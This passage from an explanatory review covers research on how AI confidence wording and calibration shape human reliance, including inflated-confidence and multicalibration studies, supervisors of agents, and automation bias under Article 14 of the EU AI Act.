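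GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese than in English, which matches how people use the two languages. But participants relied more on Japanese answers than on English ones for every kind of confidence phrase, including the weak ones, so hedges discouraged reliance less in Japanese. A developer who tunes a model's hedges on English speakers can't assume that a translation will have the same effect.

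Rathi and colleagues multiply reliance by the error rate to get an "overreliance risk". For GPT-4o, this is 7% in English and 12% in Japanese. Neither figure measures observed behaviour. Reliance and the error rate come from different questions, and participants never saw a complete answer, so they couldn't reject one that looked wrong.

Relying on strong wording is sometimes reasonable. Suppose looking up an answer takes one minute and acting on a wrong one wastes five. Relying on the answer then saves time on average if fewer than 20% of answers are wrong, so it would be reasonable with GPT-4o in all four languages but not with Llama-3.1-8B in any of them. The participants had no way to know which model they were using. The phrase "I'm certain" means little without a record of how often the model is right when it uses those words.

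### When overstated confidence helps

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) found that people can do better with advice stated with more confidence than its accuracy justifies. Participants dated paintings, recognized cities in photos, detected sarcasm and guessed people's incomes from census data, choosing between two answers each time. The "AI" advice was the average answer of earlier participants, and its confidence was roughly calibrated.

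People's main error was relying too little on this advice. They left their response completely unchanged about half the time. On the paintings, advice raised their accuracy from 64% to 76%, although the advice alone was right about 90% of the time.

The researchers fitted a model of how people respond to advice, then used it to choose a new display formula. If *A* is the log-odds of the calibrated confidence in the advised answer, people saw

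$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha A+\beta)}}.$$

If α and β are both 1, for example, a calibrated confidence of 60% would appear as 80%, and 80% would appear as 92%. The advised answer and the order of the scores stay the same.

The researchers then randomly gave people either the original or the inflated scores. Among participants in the UK, inflated scores raised final accuracy by 8.5 points on the paintings and 1.7 points on the city photos. The improvement was statistically significant when these results were combined with earlier American results on the same two tasks. In the American experiment, the gains were smaller on the sarcasm and census tasks, where the advice was less accurate.

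This seems to contradict the experiments by Li and colleagues, where inflated confidence did harm. The results probably differ because of how much better the AI was than the person. Inflated confidence makes people switch to the AI's answer more often, which helps only when the AI is right and the person is wrong. The last column below estimates how often this happens among cases where exactly one of them is right, assuming that their mistakes are independent.

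| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Share where the AI is the one that's right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 63.7% | 90.1% | 84% |
| City photos (Vodrahalli and colleagues) | 70.7% | 87.5% | 74% |
| Census data | 70.1% | 78.1% | 60% |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 78.1% | 57% |
| City photos (Li and colleagues) | 65.1% | 70.0% | 56% |

On the paintings, pushing people towards the AI is likely to help, even if the push is crude. On the city photos used by Li and colleagues, it is about as likely to hurt as to help, and the people persuaded by extra confidence may be the ones who had good reason to resist. A VLM that is right on 60% of medical questions, as some open models are, would presumably be less accurate than the radiologist reading its answers, so inflating its confidence would mostly spread its mistakes.

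Vodrahalli and colleagues say that their method isn't suitable for practical use and that it can mislead people. Their participants answered 32 questions and never learned which advice was wrong. People who use a system every day would find out that the answers it gives with 92% confidence are right only 80% of the time, and might then trust it less than if its scores had been accurate. If an AI is far better than its users at a task, the team deploying it could tell them so, or let it handle some cases automatically, without distorting the scores.

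### Confidence that fits the person's own

Calibrated scores can mislead in a different way when the person has information that the AI lacks. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) assume that a rational person is at least as willing to act when the AI's confidence is higher. They prove that, in some situations, no one who behaves this way can make the best decisions, even if the AI is perfectly calibrated.

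Suppose an AI estimates the chance that an X-ray shows fluid around the lungs. Its scores are calibrated over 200 patients, 100 of whom get 40% and 100 get 80%. The doctor has also formed an opinion, and knows which patients recently had surgery. The AI doesn't have this information and sometimes mistakes the after-effects of surgery for fluid.

| Doctor's own suspicion | Fluid found when the AI says 40% | Fluid found when the AI says 80% |
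|---|---|---|
| Low | 15 of 50 (30%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| High | 25 of 50 (50%) | 79 of 90 (88%) |
| All patients | 40 of 100 (40%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |

Suppose a further scan is worthwhile when the chance of fluid is above 20%. The doctor should then scan a low-suspicion patient if the AI's score is 40% but not if it is 80%. No sensible doctor would infer that rule from the scores. They will either scan ten low-suspicion patients with a score of 80% to find one case of fluid or, worse, skip the 50 with a score of 40%, of whom 15 have fluid.

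The remedy is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the person's own confidence, which is a form of *multicalibration*. In the example, the AI would show 30% or 10% when the doctor's suspicion is low, and 50% or 88% when it is high. This requires the doctor to record an opinion before seeing the AI's, and the developer to have enough past cases at every level. With only ten low-suspicion patients at a score of 80%, the corrected figure of 10% would be very uncertain.

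The 2023 paper tested the idea on existing data from the same four tasks that Vodrahalli and colleagues used. People with AI advice outperformed the AI alone only on the city photos task, where the AI's confidence also best fitted people's own. This agrees with the theory, but the tasks differ in many other ways, so the result can't show that the fit was the cause. The paper says its conclusions should be treated with caution.

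*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports a later controlled test in which 703 people played a card game. Each round, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile, saw a calibrated AI's confidence that the card was red, and guessed again. The researchers controlled how well the players' confidence fitted the AI's by choosing which cards the players saw.

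When a player's first guess was poor, the final guess was at least 15 percentage points better in the groups with a good fit. But those players had also seen different cards, so the groups differed in the players' own information as well as in the fit. A cleaner comparison kept the poorly fitting group's cards and used multicalibration to change only the AI's scores. This cut the worst mismatch from 0.20 to 0.12 and improved final guesses by about 2 points. The evidence for this gain was strong when the first guess had been good and weak when it had been poor.

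A 2-point gain is small compared with the 5 points people lost in the experiments by Li and colleagues when scores were 10 points off. The two tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but a team with limited data would do better to fix ordinary calibration first. Calibrating by the person's own confidence makes most sense where experts know things the AI can't see and already record a first opinion.

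### Clinicians, blind users and people who supervise agents

Several of these experiments used images, so their results aren't limited to text. But the participants were members of the public who could see the picture and had little to lose from a mistake. None of the experiments tested clinicians at work, blind people asking about photos, or people supervising an agent.

Clinicians differ from the participants in Li and colleagues' experiments in both skill and stakes. A specialist should be better at rejecting wrong advice, but may also be more inclined to reject correct advice. Li and colleagues expect people to be more cautious in high-risk settings, where fear of loss is stronger. That caution could reduce the harm from overconfidence and increase the harm from underconfidence, but their experiments can't show by how much. Miscalibration could also be much larger in practice. The experiments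 shifted confidence by 10 points, while open VLMs have been overconfident by 19 to 34 points on medical questions.

Blind users often can't form a first answer from the photo, so RAIR and RSR don't apply to them. If someone asks whether a carton of milk has expired, they can accept the answer, take another photo, or ask a sighted person. The closest studies are Steyvers and colleagues', whose readers mostly lacked the knowledge to check an answer, and Rathi and colleagues', whose participants chose whether to rely on an answer or look it up. Both suggest that an answer's wording would strongly affect what a blind user does, and that a long description could make a wrong answer more convincing. Blind people who use such tools daily may have learned to be more sceptical than these studies suggest.

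People who supervise agents have to judge a whole trajectory rather than a single answer. A coding agent might ask for approval of a command after 30 steps, and the supervisor usually hasn't worked on the problem independently. A long, tidy log could raise the supervisor's confidence, as a long explanation does. It could also let the supervisor see mistakes that a short summary would omit. The text studies don't show which effect is stronger.

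Researchers could show supervisors logs that differ only in their confidence scores and count how many faulty actions the supervisors approve. They would need to plant the faults, with about 170 faulty actions in each group to detect a fall in the share caught from 60% to 45%. If only 5% of actions were faulty, each group would have to review about 3,400 actions. Planting a higher share of faults would reduce that number but could make supervisors more alert than usual.

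All of these experiments lasted one session, and participants got little or no feedback while using the AI. A radiologist who works with the same system for a year will learn the outcome of some cases and may correct for its overconfidence, or may instead stop checking its answers after hundreds of correct ones in a row.

### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must supply these systems in a way that lets overseers remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. This is especially important for systems that give information or recommendations for decisions that people make.

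The overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 14 does not require a confidence score, and it sets no standard for calibration or for how much overreliance is acceptable. A provider could show a badly calibrated confidence percentage beside a warning about automation bias. Experiments by Li and colleagues give reason to doubt that the warning would be enough, since participants who knew about the miscalibration made different mistakes but not significantly fewer.

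These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The Act as passed in 2024 includes medical devices among those products, so the later date would normally apply to a system that reads chest X-rays. An agent that fixes software bugs would not usually count as high-risk, so Article 14 would not usually cover the people who supervise it.
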